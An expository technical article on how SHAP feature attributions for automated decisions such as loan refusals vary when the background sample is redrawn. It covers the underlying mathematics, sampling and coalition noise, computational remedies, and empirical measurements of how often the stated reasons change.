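# Explanation stability across background samples as a criterion for automated decisions

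## What is a background sample, and what would a stability requirement demand?

Feature attribution explains a machine-learning model's output for one case by giving each input feature a number for how much it moved that output. Organisations in lending, healthcare and public services use these numbers to give reasons for automated decisions. SHAP, one of the most widely used families of methods for computing them, compares the case with a sample of other cases, called the background sample. A different sample can produce different numbers even when the model and the case stay the same. This raises the question of whether an automated decision should stand when the reasons given for it depend on which sample the software happened to draw.

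*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a refused loan applicant whose top three reasons changed entirely between two runs of the explanation. The applicant is number 187 in German Credit, a public dataset of about a thousand borrowers. The model, a neural network, put the probability of bad credit risk at 0.94. One run ranked the size of the loan, the applicant's existing credits and the loan's duration highest. Another run, with the same model, applicant and score, ranked savings, the state of the checking account and credit history highest. Over five runs, six different features appeared in the top three, and none appeared there in more than three runs. This case is extreme. For the median applicant in the same data, three features stayed in the top three in at least four of the five runs. But according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for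 Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), creditors in the US must state the "principal reasons" for a refusal, so a refusal letter has to give reasons even when the explanation is this unstable.

### How SHAP arrives at an attribution

The arithmetic comes from game theory. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain it with a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up that day. To find one employee's share, take every possible group of the others, note how much the profit rises when the employee joins, and average the rises with suitable weights. The result is the employee's Shapley value. For a model, the features take the place of the employees and the output takes the place of the profit. If the model has $d$ features, which together form the set $N$, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

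$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $S$ is a coalition, a set of features that keep the case's own values, and $v(S)$ is the coalition value, roughly the expected output when only those features are known. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random ordering of the features. The formula therefore averages what feature $i$ adds when features are added one at a time, across every possible order. The attributions sum to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$, the difference between the output for this case and the output with nothing known.

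The difficulty is in $v(S)$. A credit model cannot usually run on an application with blank fields, so something has to fill the blanks. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP and with it Kernel SHAP, a version that needs only the model's outputs. Kernel SHAP treats the known and unknown features as independent and fills the blanks with values from other cases. The population that supplies those cases is the reference distribution, for example all applicants or only the accepted ones (which of them is the right one is a separate problem from redraws). The background sample is a finite set of $K$ cases from that population. With background rows $z^{(1)},\dots,z^{(K)}$, the coalition value for a case $x$ and a model $f$ is

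$$v(S)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\bigl(x_S,\;z^{(k)}_{N\setminus S}\bigr)$$

This is the mean model output when the features in $S$ keep the case's values and the other features take theirs from the background rows.

Lundberg and Lee also proved that only one attribution of this additive kind has a certain set of desirable properties, and people often cite this as a reason to prefer Shapley values. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) points out that different ways of filling the blanks give different functions $v$, and so different Shapley values for the same model and case. One can fill them from a single baseline case, the whole population, or only the members of the population who match the applicant on the known features. Lundberg and Lee's proof takes $v$ as given, so it does not determine which of these to use.

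A small invented model shows the steps. It has two yes-or-no features, whether the applicant has savings and whether the loan is long. Its risk score is 0.2 for savings and a short loan, 0.4 for no savings and a short loan, 0.3 for savings and a long loan, and 0.9 for no savings and a long loan. The applicant has no savings and wants a long loan, so the score is 0.9. The background sample has two rows. Row A has savings and a short loan, and row B has no savings and a short loan.

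| Features kept at the applicant's values | Output, rest from row A | Output, rest from row B | Coalition value |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| savings | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| loan length | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With two features there are two orders, each with weight one half. Savings adds 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 when it comes first and 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 when it comes second, so its attribution is 0.2. Loan length adds 0.3 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, so its attribution is 0.4. The two attributions sum to 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, as they should. Loan length is the leading feature, the one with the largest absolute attribution.

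Now suppose the draw had included a row C, with savings and a long loan, instead of row B. The coalition values become 0.25, 0.65, 0.3 and 0.9, so the attribution of savings rises to 0.5 and that of loan length falls to 0.15. Savings is now the leading reason instead of loan length, though the applicant's score is still 0.9.

Merrick and Taly (2019) proved in *The Explanation Game* that an attribution of this kind is the average of the attributions one would get against each reference case alone. Against row B, which also has no savings, savings gets 0 because it cannot account for any of the difference, and loan length gets 0.5. Against row C, savings gets 0.6 and loan length gets 0. The switch occurs because the average depends on which cases are in the sample.

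Not all of this comes from random sampling. In one of Merrick and Taly's examples, a model recommends movers only if they are male and good lifters, so it treats the two features alike. Kernel SHAP still gives a male good lifter 0.05 for being male and 0.45 for lifting, because 90% of the population is male and only half can lift well. Merrick and Taly computed those figures from the full population, so drawing another sample would not remove the difference.

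The full computation quickly becomes large for real models. German Credit, as Hwang and colleagues use it, has 16 features and 790 training cases, so explaining one applicant exactly takes 65,536 coalitions and about 52 million model outputs. Software therefore uses fewer background cases and fewer coalitions. For larger problems, the SHAP library's documentation recommends replacing the whole training set with a single reference value or a summary of the data. Hwang and colleagues used 100 background cases and at most 1,024 coalitions. The target attribution is the one that the whole reference distribution and every coalition would give. Each actual computation, called a run, estimates it.

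From here on, explanation stability means agreement between runs that use different background samples but the same model and case. Runs may agree on the leading feature or on the top-k set, the k features with the largest absolute attributions, regardless of order. The example of Applicant 187 doesn't fully isolate the effect of the background sample. The random seed in that experiment controlled the background but not which coalitions Kernel SHAP sampled, so some of the disagreement may come from the coalitions.

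### Other meanings of stability

In much of the literature, stability means that similar cases get similar explanations. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) reviews metrics for how much attributions change when the input changes slightly. People who receive explanations may well expect this sort of stability. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical 32-year-old whose bank refuses her a loan and advises her to raise her account balance by 10,000 dollars. She might assume that other people in their early thirties with similar finances would get the same advice, but that depends on the shape of the model's decision boundary. Redrawing the background sample does not test whether similar applicants get similar explanations. An exact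 explanation with a fixed background is the same every time it is computed, yet the explanation for an applicant one year older could be quite different.

Other studies change the model. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) reports that, on German Credit, individual models of similar accuracy agree on average on fewer than two of the five most important features. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) used 24 datasets to compare models that make identical predictions. In more than a third of the comparisons, the rank correlation between the models' attributions was below 0.5. Tree-based and linear models disagreed with each other far more than models of the same type did. Such differences can be genuine, because two models may reach the same verdict in different ways, and each explanation is then correct for its own model.

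Different explanation methods also give conflicting explanations of the same model. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 had often run into this. These conflicts are also partly excusable, because the methods can measure different quantities. LIME, the main alternative to SHAP, fits a simple model to the neighbourhood of the case and reports that model's coefficients, which are not Shapley values.

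When the background sample is redrawn from the same reference distribution, the model, the case, the method and the comparison population all stay the same, so there is only one target attribution. If two runs then rank different features first, at least one of them is wrong, unless the top features are tied. Background instability is therefore a clearer defect than other kinds of instability, though perhaps a less fundamental one, because it comes from the computation and not the model.

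The effect of the background sample is also easy to miss. Conti and colleagues gave LIME and SHAP the same background dataset and ran each method 50 times per case. On two of their four datasets, the SHAP values were identical to decimal precision. A lender who uses one saved background file for every explanation could see the same stability without learning what another file would have produced.

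### Four rules that the requirement could mean

Requiring a lender to "rely only on stable attributions" could mean any of four rules, which differ mostly in what happens to the decision. The withholding and referral rules are stability requirements in the full sense, because they let the automated decision stand only if its explanation is stable enough across runs. The stable-reasons and downstream rules let the decision stand either way and restrict how the explanation is used.

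Under the *withholding rule*, the lender does not issue the automated decision if the explanation fails the test, so Applicant 187 gets no refusal, at least for now. The rule does not specify the next step, which might be a simpler model, a request for more documents, or a human decision. Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, built a system close to this. It scores the quality of each explanation and returns neither the explanation nor the prediction if the score falls below a threshold. The score is based on stability, faithfulness (whether the explanation matches what the model responds to) and the attributions, and the system is trained on labels that include human judgements of plausibility. But their experiments use the fixed training set as the background, so the results do not show how such a system would perform if the background were redrawn.

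Under the *referral rule*, a person makes the decision, so the rule must also specify what that person sees. Reviewers who receive the 0.94 and the three reasons from one run may simply repeat them. If they receive only the application, they have to judge it afresh, and may still refuse it. Stradiotti and colleagues worry that poor explanations persuade people to accept wrong predictions, which is a reason to keep the unstable explanation out of the file, or at least to show several runs side by side.

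Under the *stable-reasons rule*, the lender issues the decision but states only the reasons that persist when the background sample is redrawn. Hwang and colleagues offer a simple version, a "stable core" of the features that rank in the top three in at least four of five runs. They present it as an illustration, not a validated safety threshold. The k-stability measure of Conti and colleagues is stricter because the order of the features must hold as well as the membership. It collects each feature's scores over many runs and keeps the longest stretch from the top of the ranking in which the features' score distributions stay sufficiently far apart. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) applies the same idea when the model varies instead of the background sample. It presents only statements on which a range of good models agree. For one person, it dropped the type of employment from the explanation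 even though the average model gave that feature a negative attribution.

This rule has a weakness when the stable core is empty, as it is for applicant 187. The lender then has a refusal but no reasons to put in the letter, so it must either send the letter without reasons or fall back on withholding or referral.

The *downstream rule* would let a program use another program's attributions only if they remain stable when the background sample is redrawn. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes a step that uses attributions this way. It computes the Shapley value of each group of features against applicants who passed, averages over those applicants, and takes the group with the largest result as the leading candidate for the refusal reason. The nearest existing tool is probably the measure that Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) propose in *RoSHAP*,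 which ranks features higher if their attributions are active, strong and stable. They evaluate how well it finds the features that carry signal, rather than how well it vets the reasons for one refusal.

Ignoring unstable attributions can be the less cautious choice. Suppose a lender's software sends a refusal for a discrimination check whenever age is among the top three features. If age ranks that high in only two runs out of five, the downstream rule ignores the result and the software skips the check, even though the case arguably deserves a second look. A lender who cares more about catching such cases would want one run out of five to be enough to trigger the check.

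## Why do attributions change when the background is redrawn, and can more computation stop it?

Redrawing the background changes an attribution because an attribution is an average over a random sample, and two samples rarely have the same average. Merrick and Taly showed that an attribution is the mean of the attributions against single reference cases, so we can calculate how large the changes should be and how fast they shrink as the sample grows. Kernel SHAP also chooses coalitions at random, which adds a different kind of variation. More computation reduces both kinds, though the amounts needed are very different, and it can't settle everything.

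### An attribution is a sample mean

To see why the result holds, let $v_k(S)=f(x_S,z^{(k)}_{N\setminus S})$ be the coalition value with background row $k$ alone. The coalition value for the whole sample is the mean of these. The Shapley formula multiplies differences between coalition values by fixed weights and adds them up, so it makes no difference whether one averages over the rows before applying the formula or afterwards:

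$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} w_S\Bigl[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(v_k(S\cup\{i\})-v_k(S)\bigr)\Bigr]=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\phi_i^{(k)}$$

Here $w_S$ is the weight of coalition $S$ in the Shapley formula, and $\phi_i^{(k)}$ is the attribution of feature $i$ computed against background row $k$ alone. The argument requires no assumptions about the model, so it holds for both neural networks and simple scorecards.

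If the rows are independent draws from the reference distribution, the $K$ single-reference attributions are independent draws as well. Their mean is then right on average, and its standard error, the typical distance from the target attribution, is

$$\mathrm{SE}(\phi_i)=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{K}}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the single-reference attributions. Merrick and Taly estimate $\sigma_i$ from the sample itself and add and subtract 1.96 standard errors to get a 95% confidence interval. This needs no redraws and no further model outputs, but the software has to keep the $K$ separate attributions instead of only their mean.

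The two-feature credit model from the previous section shows what determines $\sigma_i$. The applicant has no savings and wants a long loan. Suppose the four possible kinds of applicant are equally common in the reference distribution.

| Reference case | Savings | Loan length | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| savings, short loan | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| no savings, short loan | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| savings, long loan | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
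| no savings, long loan | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean (target attribution) | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Standard deviation | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.39 |

Savings ranks first, ahead of loan length by only 0.05. With 100 background cases, the standard errors are 0.026 for savings and 0.021 for loan length, but the standard error of their difference is 0.039, nearly as large as the gap. Loan length would rank first in about one run in ten. The difference varies more than either attribution because the two tend to move in opposite directions. A reference case that shifts credit towards savings usually shifts it away from loan length. Judging whether an order is secure therefore requires the spread of the difference, which can't be calculated from the two separate intervals.

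For a linear model the mechanism is even plainer. If the model multiplies each feature by a coefficient $\beta_i$ and adds up the results, the attribution, as Chen and colleagues give it, is

$$\phi_i=\beta_i\,(x_i-\bar z_i)$$

where $\bar z_i$ is the background mean of the feature. A redraw can change the attribution only by changing that mean. Say a risk score rises by 0.01 for each month of the loan, the applicant wants 36 months and the background averages 21. The attribution is 0.15. If loan durations have a standard deviation of 12 months, the mean of 100 cases has a standard error of 1.2 months and the attribution one of 0.012. The error is the same for every applicant, so it matters most for those close to the average. Someone who wants 22 months gets an attribution of 0.01, and another draw could easily turn it negative.

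For a linear model, a single artificial row holding the mean of every feature gives the same attributions as the full data, so there is no need to sample. This doesn't work for models with curves or interactions, because the output for an average case generally differs from the average of the outputs. For those models, using one summary row as the background gives attributions that never vary, but they are measured against the output for that row instead of the average output over the data.

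### How wide the interval can be

Merrick and Taly trained gradient-boosted trees, a model that adds up many small decision trees, to predict hourly bike rentals from five features. They then explained its prediction of 210 rentals for 9 pm on a day in May 2012. With 100 randomly chosen references, the hour of the day had an attribution of −10, with a 95% interval from −36 to 15. The interval for whether it was a working day ran from −1 to 12. Both intervals include zero, so 100 references were too few to establish whether either feature raised or lowered the prediction. With the full test set as references, the intervals narrowed to 0.0 to 5.1 for hour and 0.6 to 2.0 for working day.

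These figures fit the square-root rule well. The test set contains the hours of 2012, at most 8,784, so it is nearly 90 times as large as the small sample, and the interval for hour became about ten times narrower. By the same rule, the single-reference attributions of hour must have a standard deviation of about 130 rentals, although their mean is only 3.

The spread is so large because attributions are positive in some comparisons and negative in others. When Merrick and Taly clustered the references, hour had a mean attribution of +140 against one group, about 28% of the references, whose average prediction was only 28 rentals. It had a mean attribution of −247 against another group, about a tenth of the references, whose average prediction was 375. Hour had the largest absolute attribution in over 60% of the single-reference comparisons, but it ranked behind temperature (47) and humidity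 (7) in the overall mean.

Ranking by absolute value makes the problem worse for a feature like this. With a standard error of 13, even a feature whose target attribution is zero would show an absolute attribution of about 10 in a typical run. Noise therefore raises such features in the ranking and may put them among the stated reasons when they don't belong there.

### When two features change places

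A refusal letter depends on the order of the features, so what counts is the gap between neighbours. Suppose two features both raise an applicant's risk score, the first by 0.008 more than the second, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.10 across single references. With $K=100$, the standard error of the difference is $0.10/\sqrt{100}=0.01$, which is larger than the gap. Treating the error as normally distributed, the probability that one run reverses the two features is

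$$p=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{0.008}{0.01}\right)=\Phi(-0.8)\approx 0.21$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two independent runs disagree when exactly one of them gets the order wrong, which has probability $2p(1-p)$, or about one third. All five of five runs would agree on the order only about 30% of the time.

| Background cases $K$ | Standard error of the difference | One run reverses the order | Two runs disagree | Two runs disagree if the gap is only 0.002 |
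|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0100 | 21% | 33% | 49% |
| 400 | 0.0050 | 5.5% | 10% | 45% |
| 600 | 0.0041 | 2.5% | 4.9% | 43% |
| 1,600 | 0.0025 | 0.07% | 0.1% | 33% |

The gap reaches 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, at $(1.96\times 0.10/0.008)^2$, or about 600, references. At that size, about one pair of runs in twenty still disagrees. At 1,600 references, only about one pair in a thousand does.

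The last column shows how much this depends on the gap. A gap one quarter as large requires sixteen times as many references for the same reliability. If the two target attributions are exactly equal, increasing $K$ does not make their order more stable. Both estimates converge to the same number, but either is equally likely to be slightly higher, so two runs disagree half the time, however large they are. This disagreement is harmless in one sense, because neither order is wrong, but a rule that accepts only one order will still reject the explanation. It would be more sensible to report that the two features count about equally.

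### Coalition sampling

So far we have assumed that each run evaluates all $2^d$ coalitions of the $d$ features, but Kernel SHAP usually evaluates only some. It fits a linear formula that predicts a coalition's value based on which features it includes, and reports the coefficients as attributions. The coefficients equal the Shapley values if the fit uses every coalition and the right weights. If it uses a random selection of coalitions, the coefficients are estimates that change with the selection, even if the background stays the same.

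The selection isn't entirely random. Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2023), in *Shaping Up SHAP*, describe it in terms of layers. Layer 1 contains the coalitions with exactly one feature present or exactly one absent, layer 2 those with two present or two absent, and so on. A coalition of size $s$ has the weight

$$\pi(s)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)}$$

which is highest in layer 1 and falls towards the middle sizes. Kernel SHAP fills the layers in order for as long as the budget allows and the next layer carries enough weight, then draws the remaining coalitions at random from all the other layers. With 15 features and a budget of 1,200, it takes all 30 coalitions of layer 1 and all 210 of layer 2. The other 960 are a random selection from the 32,526 that remain.

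Kelodjou and colleagues measured the effect by explaining one case 20 times with identical settings. The case came from Dry Bean, a dataset with 16 features, and each explanation was limited to four of them. With a budget of 200 coalitions, the overlap between the explanations was 0.74, where 1 means that they all included the same features. The researchers conclude that the choice of coalitions is the main source of Kernel SHAP's instability. That conclusion holds for reruns with an unchanged background, which is what they tested, but it doesn't show that coalitions matter more than the background when both vary.

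The total variance from the two kinds of noise is roughly the sum of a background part, which falls as $K$ grows, and a coalition part, which falls as the number of coalitions grows. Kernel SHAP evaluates the same list of coalitions against every background row, so raising $K$ does not reduce the coalition part. If a lender raises $K$ from 100 to 1,600 and the reasons still change, the remaining coalition variance may be the cause.

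Merrick and Taly also give an interval that covers noise from both the references and the feature orderings. For each reference case, they draw a fresh random set of orderings and compute a rough attribution from those orderings alone. The standard deviation of these rough attributions, divided by the square root of their number, then includes both sources of noise. The method requires an unbiased estimator, and random orderings provide one. Merrick and Taly knew of no proof that Kernel SHAP's regression is unbiased, but Chen and colleagues report later work that proved it for one version and showed that any bias in the original vanishes as the number of coalitions grows.

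Whether coalition noise is present depends on the number of features. In the experiments of Hwang and colleagues, the budget of 1,024 covers every coalition for datasets with up to ten features, but only 1.6% of coalitions for German Credit.

### The price of a larger background

The most direct remedy is to increase $K$, the number of background cases. Halving the error from the background takes four times as many cases, and therefore four times the computation, because the number of model outputs is the number of background cases times the number of coalitions. Hwang and colleagues report that one run over 9,000 borrowers, with 100 background cases and 1,024 coalitions, took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or just under ten seconds per borrower. At the same rate, 1,600 background cases would take about two and a half minutes per borrower, or about 16 days for all 9,000.

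Waiting 16 days is not feasible for someone who explains a whole portfolio every night, but a lender who has to justify one refusal can easily wait two and a half minutes. So when the reasons for a single refusal change between runs at $K=100$, the cause may be a default setting rather than a limit on what the lender could compute. Defaults have a strong influence here because the SHAP library prints a warning about slow run times when the background has more than 100 cases.

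A stability requirement would already involve some of this computation. If a lender tests an explanation with five runs of 100 cases, the mean of those runs is as precise as a single run of 500. In the ranking example, the mean would reverse the two features with probability 0.04, compared with 0.21 for any single run. Publishing only one of the five runs loses that precision. The lender could also keep sampling until a ranking is statistically settled, which concentrates the computation on the cases with small gaps.

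### Using the whole training set

If the background is the entire training set, every run uses the same rows, so the background adds no variation. If every coalition is also included, two runs agree exactly. But they agree because the rows are fixed, as they would be with any saved background file, and this would happen whether the training set had 50 cases or 50,000.

Whether using the full training set as the background eliminates sampling error depends on the reference distribution. If the lender wants to compare the applicant with these particular past borrowers, the training set is the whole reference distribution, and the attribution computed from it is the target. If the lender wants to compare the applicant with the sort of people who apply for loans, the training set is itself a sample from that population, and another year's borrowers would have produced different attributions.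 Merrick and Taly's interval of 0.0 to 5.1 for the full test set makes sense only in this second case.

A bootstrap measures this remaining uncertainty by drawing new backgrounds of the same size from the training set with replacement, so some borrowers appear more than once and others not at all. For the ranking example with the 790 training cases of German Credit, the standard error of the difference is $0.10/\sqrt{790}$, or 0.0036. About 1.2% of bootstrap backgrounds would reverse the two features, and two such backgrounds would disagree on the order about 2.4% of the time. With the 36,000 training cases of the larger credit dataset that Hwang and colleagues use, a gap of this size would practically never be reversed.

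The same issue affects redraws that use most of the training set. Two backgrounds of 700 cases, drawn without replacement from 790, share at least 610 of them. Relative to the full set, the standard error of each is about a third of what it would be with 700 independent draws. The runs in such a test agree largely because they contain the same people. A stability requirement therefore needs to specify how the redraws are made, or a lender could pass it by making the samples overlap.

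The computation needed to use the full dataset as the background depends heavily on the dataset's size. The full German Credit set is about eight times as large as a background of 100, while the larger dataset is 360 times as large and would take close to an hour per borrower at the rate above.

### Exact computation

Evaluating every coalition removes the coalition noise, but each additional feature doubles the number of coalitions, so 23 features have more than eight million. The computation is still feasible at 16 features. On Dry Bean, Kelodjou and colleagues needed between 0.8 and 7.4 seconds per case, depending on the model, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 seconds for Kernel SHAP with 2,000 coalitions. An exact explanation of applicant 187 needs 52 million model outputs, which would take about 80 minutes at the speed of Hwang and colleagues' GPU run. Their timing comes from another dataset,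 so the true figure could be quite different, but that is still a feasible amount of work for one contested refusal.

Shapley values can be computed much faster for decision trees. An applicant reaches a given leaf only by meeting the conditions along the path to it. Suppose the applicant is compared with one reference case. If only the applicant's value for a feature meets the conditions, a coalition must include that feature to reach the leaf. If only the reference case's value does, the coalition must leave the feature out. If both values meet the conditions, the feature makes no difference, and if neither does, no coalition reaches the leaf. These rules determine which coalitions reach the leaf, so a formula can give the Shapley values without listing them. Chen and colleagues describe this algorithm, Interventional TreeSHAP, which adds up the results over leaves, trees and reference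 cases. Its running time grows in proportion to the size of the trees and the number of background cases. Lenders who use tree models can therefore use the whole training set as the background, without noise from sampling coalitions.

"Exact" here refers only to the coalitions. The algorithm computes the exact attribution for the background it receives, but that background may be a random sample. In *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) quote an earlier paper's observation that the SHAP library's exact and tree explainers pick 100 rows at random when they receive a larger dataset. A lender could pass in all 36,000 training cases, choose an exact method, and get reasons that depend on 100 randomly chosen cases without noticing.

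A variant called Path-dependent TreeSHAP needs no background sample because it uses the number of training cases that went down each branch of the tree. Its results don't vary between runs, but Chen and colleagues classify it as a biased estimate of a different quantity, in which the known features give information about the missing ones. The fast methods they review for neural networks are approximations with some bias.

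### Choosing the coalitions by rule

Kelodjou and colleagues propose a way to remove the coalition noise with less computation. Their method, ST-SHAP, fills the layers in order and draws at random only within the layer where the budget runs out. In the example with 15 features and a budget of 1,200, it uses 1,150 coalitions to fill layers 1, 2 and 3, then draws the remaining 50 at random from layer 4. If the budget exactly covers complete layers, it draws nothing at random. At those budgets, repeated runs in their experiments always named the same features. This perfect agreement depended on keeping the background fixed, so it doesn't show that ST-SHAP explanations would stay the same if the background were redrawn.

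The cheapest version uses layer 1 alone, which has only $2d$ coalitions. For each feature, it takes the mean of what the feature adds on its own and what the output loses when only that feature is missing:

$$\tilde\phi_i=\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{i\})-v(\emptyset)+v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})\bigr]$$

These numbers usually don't add up to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$, so the method spreads the difference equally over all features. The result equals the Shapley value if the model has no interactions among more than two features.

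With larger interactions, Layer 1 can be systematically wrong. Suppose a model with 16 features refuses an applicant only when three conditions hold, and an applicant who meets all three is compared with a reference case that meets none. The three features involved each have a Shapley value of one third, and the other 13 have zero. Layer 1 would give each of the three 0.47 and each of the others −0.03 in every run, although the model ignores those 13 features.

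The size of the errors varies between models. Kelodjou and colleagues compared layer 1 with exact values on five datasets, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. For house prices in Boston, the average was above 0.9 with every model. For a random forest on credit-card defaults, it was 0.64 over ten cases, which means that about 18% of feature pairs were in a different order. The attribution values matched worse, averaging 0.02 on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than giving every feature the same value. This would serve a lender poorly, since the reasons would be perfectly repeatable but fairly often wrong. Completing more layers reduces the problem but takes more computation. With 57 features, the first three layers require 61,826 coalitions.

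### Choosing the background more carefully

A small background sample can also be chosen to represent the data better than a random one would. Baniecki and colleagues propose a method for this, Compress Then Explain, based on kernel thinning. This algorithm repeatedly halves the dataset while keeping the retained half as similar as possible to the half it drops. In their experiments, the final sample size was about the square root of the original, for example 128 cases out of some 20,000.

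The measure of similarity is the maximum mean discrepancy,

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\sup_{\|h\|\le 1}\bigl|\mathbb{E}_{P}\,h(Z)-\mathbb{E}_{Q}\,h(Z)\bigr|$$

where $P$ is the distribution of the full data, $Q$ that of the selected cases, and $h$ ranges over a class of smooth functions. If the discrepancy is small, the two sets of cases have nearly the same mean for every function in the class. A coalition value is also a mean, namely of the model's outputs over the background, so a sample with a small discrepancy should get the coalition values nearly right. Baniecki and colleagues prove a bound of this kind: the error in a coalition value is at most a constant, which depends on how large the model's outputs can be, times an estimate of the discrepancy. It is a worst-case bound on the values and gives no guarantee about the order of two features that are close together.

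They tested the method with neural networks on five datasets, repeating each computation 33 times and comparing the results with explanations from a much larger background. Across four versions of Shapley-based explanation, the average error was 20% to 45% lower than with random samples of the same size. On the credit dataset, the error of Kernel SHAP fell by 39%. Selecting the background cases took less than a second, even from 20,000 cases. Explaining about 9,000 cases with 128 background cases took half an hour on a personal computer, and the full reference computation took about 60 times as long. They also tried picking representative cases by clustering, but this did not consistently improve how well the sample matched the data.

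Baniecki and colleagues also describe the explanations as about 50% more stable. They measured how much the size of the average error varied from one repetition to the next. This is related to explanation stability as defined here but not the same, since two runs can have equally large errors and different leading features.

By the square-root rule, a random sample would need 2.8 times as many cases to match this 40% reduction in error, which agrees with Baniecki and colleagues' estimate of two to three times. If the remaining errors behave like those of a random sample of that larger size, two runs in the ranking example with $K=100$ would disagree about 17% of the time instead of 33%. That is a good improvement for a second of computing, but runs would still often disagree about features this close, and Hwang and colleagues found that rankings still change between runs with this method.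 Kernel thinning involves random choices, so running it again can select different cases.

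## How much do explanations change in practice?

How often a new background sample changes the stated reasons depends on how close the attributions are in real cases, which has to be measured. The usual test keeps the model and the case fixed, redraws the background several times and compares the explanations. Results vary widely. In the most thorough such test, by Hwang and colleagues, five runs disagreed on the leading feature for 8% of cases in one dataset and 68% in another. The figures also depend on what counts as a change.

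### Three measures of disagreement

The simplest measure is the Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two lists of attributions $\phi$ and $\phi'$:

$$\lVert\phi-\phi'\rVert_2=\sqrt{\sum_i(\phi_i-\phi'_i)^2}$$

It shows how far the numbers moved, but not whether the features changed places.

The top-$k$ Jaccard distance compares the top-$k$ sets $T$ and $T'$ of the two runs:

$$D_{\text{Jac}}=1-\frac{|T\cap T'|}{|T\cup T'|}$$

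The Jaccard distance between two sets of features is 0 if the sets are the same and 1 if they have no features in common. For sets of $k=3$ features, the only other possible values are 0.5, when one feature differs, and 0.8, when two differ. The order of the features within each set doesn't affect the distance.

Rank-biased overlap compares the complete rankings and gives the most weight to the top. Let $A_\ell$ be the share of features that the two rankings have in common among their first $\ell$ places. With $d$ features and $p=1-1/d$, the version that Hwang and colleagues use is

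$$\mathrm{RBO}=p^{d}+\frac{1}{d}\sum_{\ell=1}^{d}A_\ell\,p^{\ell-1}$$

Identical rankings score 1, so $1-\mathrm{RBO}$ serves as a distance.

Here are three invented runs for one loan applicant and a model with four features.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.060 | 0.050 | 0.090 |
| Loan amount | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| Loan length | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.050 |
| Credit history | 0.045 | 0.060 | 0.045 |
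| Euclidean distance from run 1 | | 0.019 | 0.030 |
| Top-3 Jaccard distance from run 1 | | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 − RBO from run 1 | | 0.39 | 0 |

Run 2 is closer to run 1 than run 3 is by Euclidean distance. But in run 2, credit history moves from last place to first and loan length drops out of the top three, while run 3 has the same ranking as run 1. The overlap shares $A_1$ to $A_4$ for runs 1 and 2 are 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 1, which gives an RBO of 0.61.

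For applicant 187 in German Credit, the top three reasons changed completely between two runs, and no two of the five runs had the same top three. Across the five runs, the loan amount's attribution ranged from 0.018 to 0.088, and its rank from first to sixth. The existing credits feature had a median attribution of 0.004, but in one run its attribution reached 0.084 and it ranked second.

For a refusal letter, the top-$k$ distance is probably the most useful of the three, with $k$ equal to the number of reasons in the letter. Rank-biased overlap also counts changes further down the list, which the applicant never sees. Euclidean distance would suit a program that uses the attributions' numerical values.

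### Five backgrounds for the same model

Hwang and colleagues used four datasets. German Credit and the larger Give Me Some Credit concern borrowers, Diabetes contains medical measurements of women of Pima heritage, and ACS Income comes from a US census survey. They trained five kinds of model on each dataset: a decision tree, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees, a multilayer perceptron (a standard neural network), and the FT-Transformer, a neural network that applies the attention mechanism of language models to tables. They then kept each trained model fixed, drew five random backgrounds of 100 training cases, and explained every test case once with each background, which gave ten pairs of explanations to compare per case.

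These are the results for the FT-Transformer with Kernel SHAP:

| Dataset | Features | Cases explained | Five runs don't all agree on the leading feature | Two runs disagree on the leading feature | Two runs disagree on the top-3 set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 198 | 8.1% | 4.4% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 79 | 11.4% | 5.9% | 30% |
| ACS Income | 8 | 9,192 | – | – | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 9,000 | 67.7% | 42.9% | 49% |

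The last column shows top-3 exceedance, Hwang and colleagues' term for the share of pairs whose Jaccard distance exceeds a threshold derived from randomly perturbed rankings. That threshold is below 0.5, so a pair exceeds it if even one of the top three features differs.

The leading feature was fairly stable on the two small datasets. The percentages are rough because they correspond to 16 loan applicants and 9 patients, and a separately trained FT-Transformer gave 13.9% on Diabetes instead of 11.4%. The top-3 set changed much more often than the leading feature because the third and fourth features are often close in importance.

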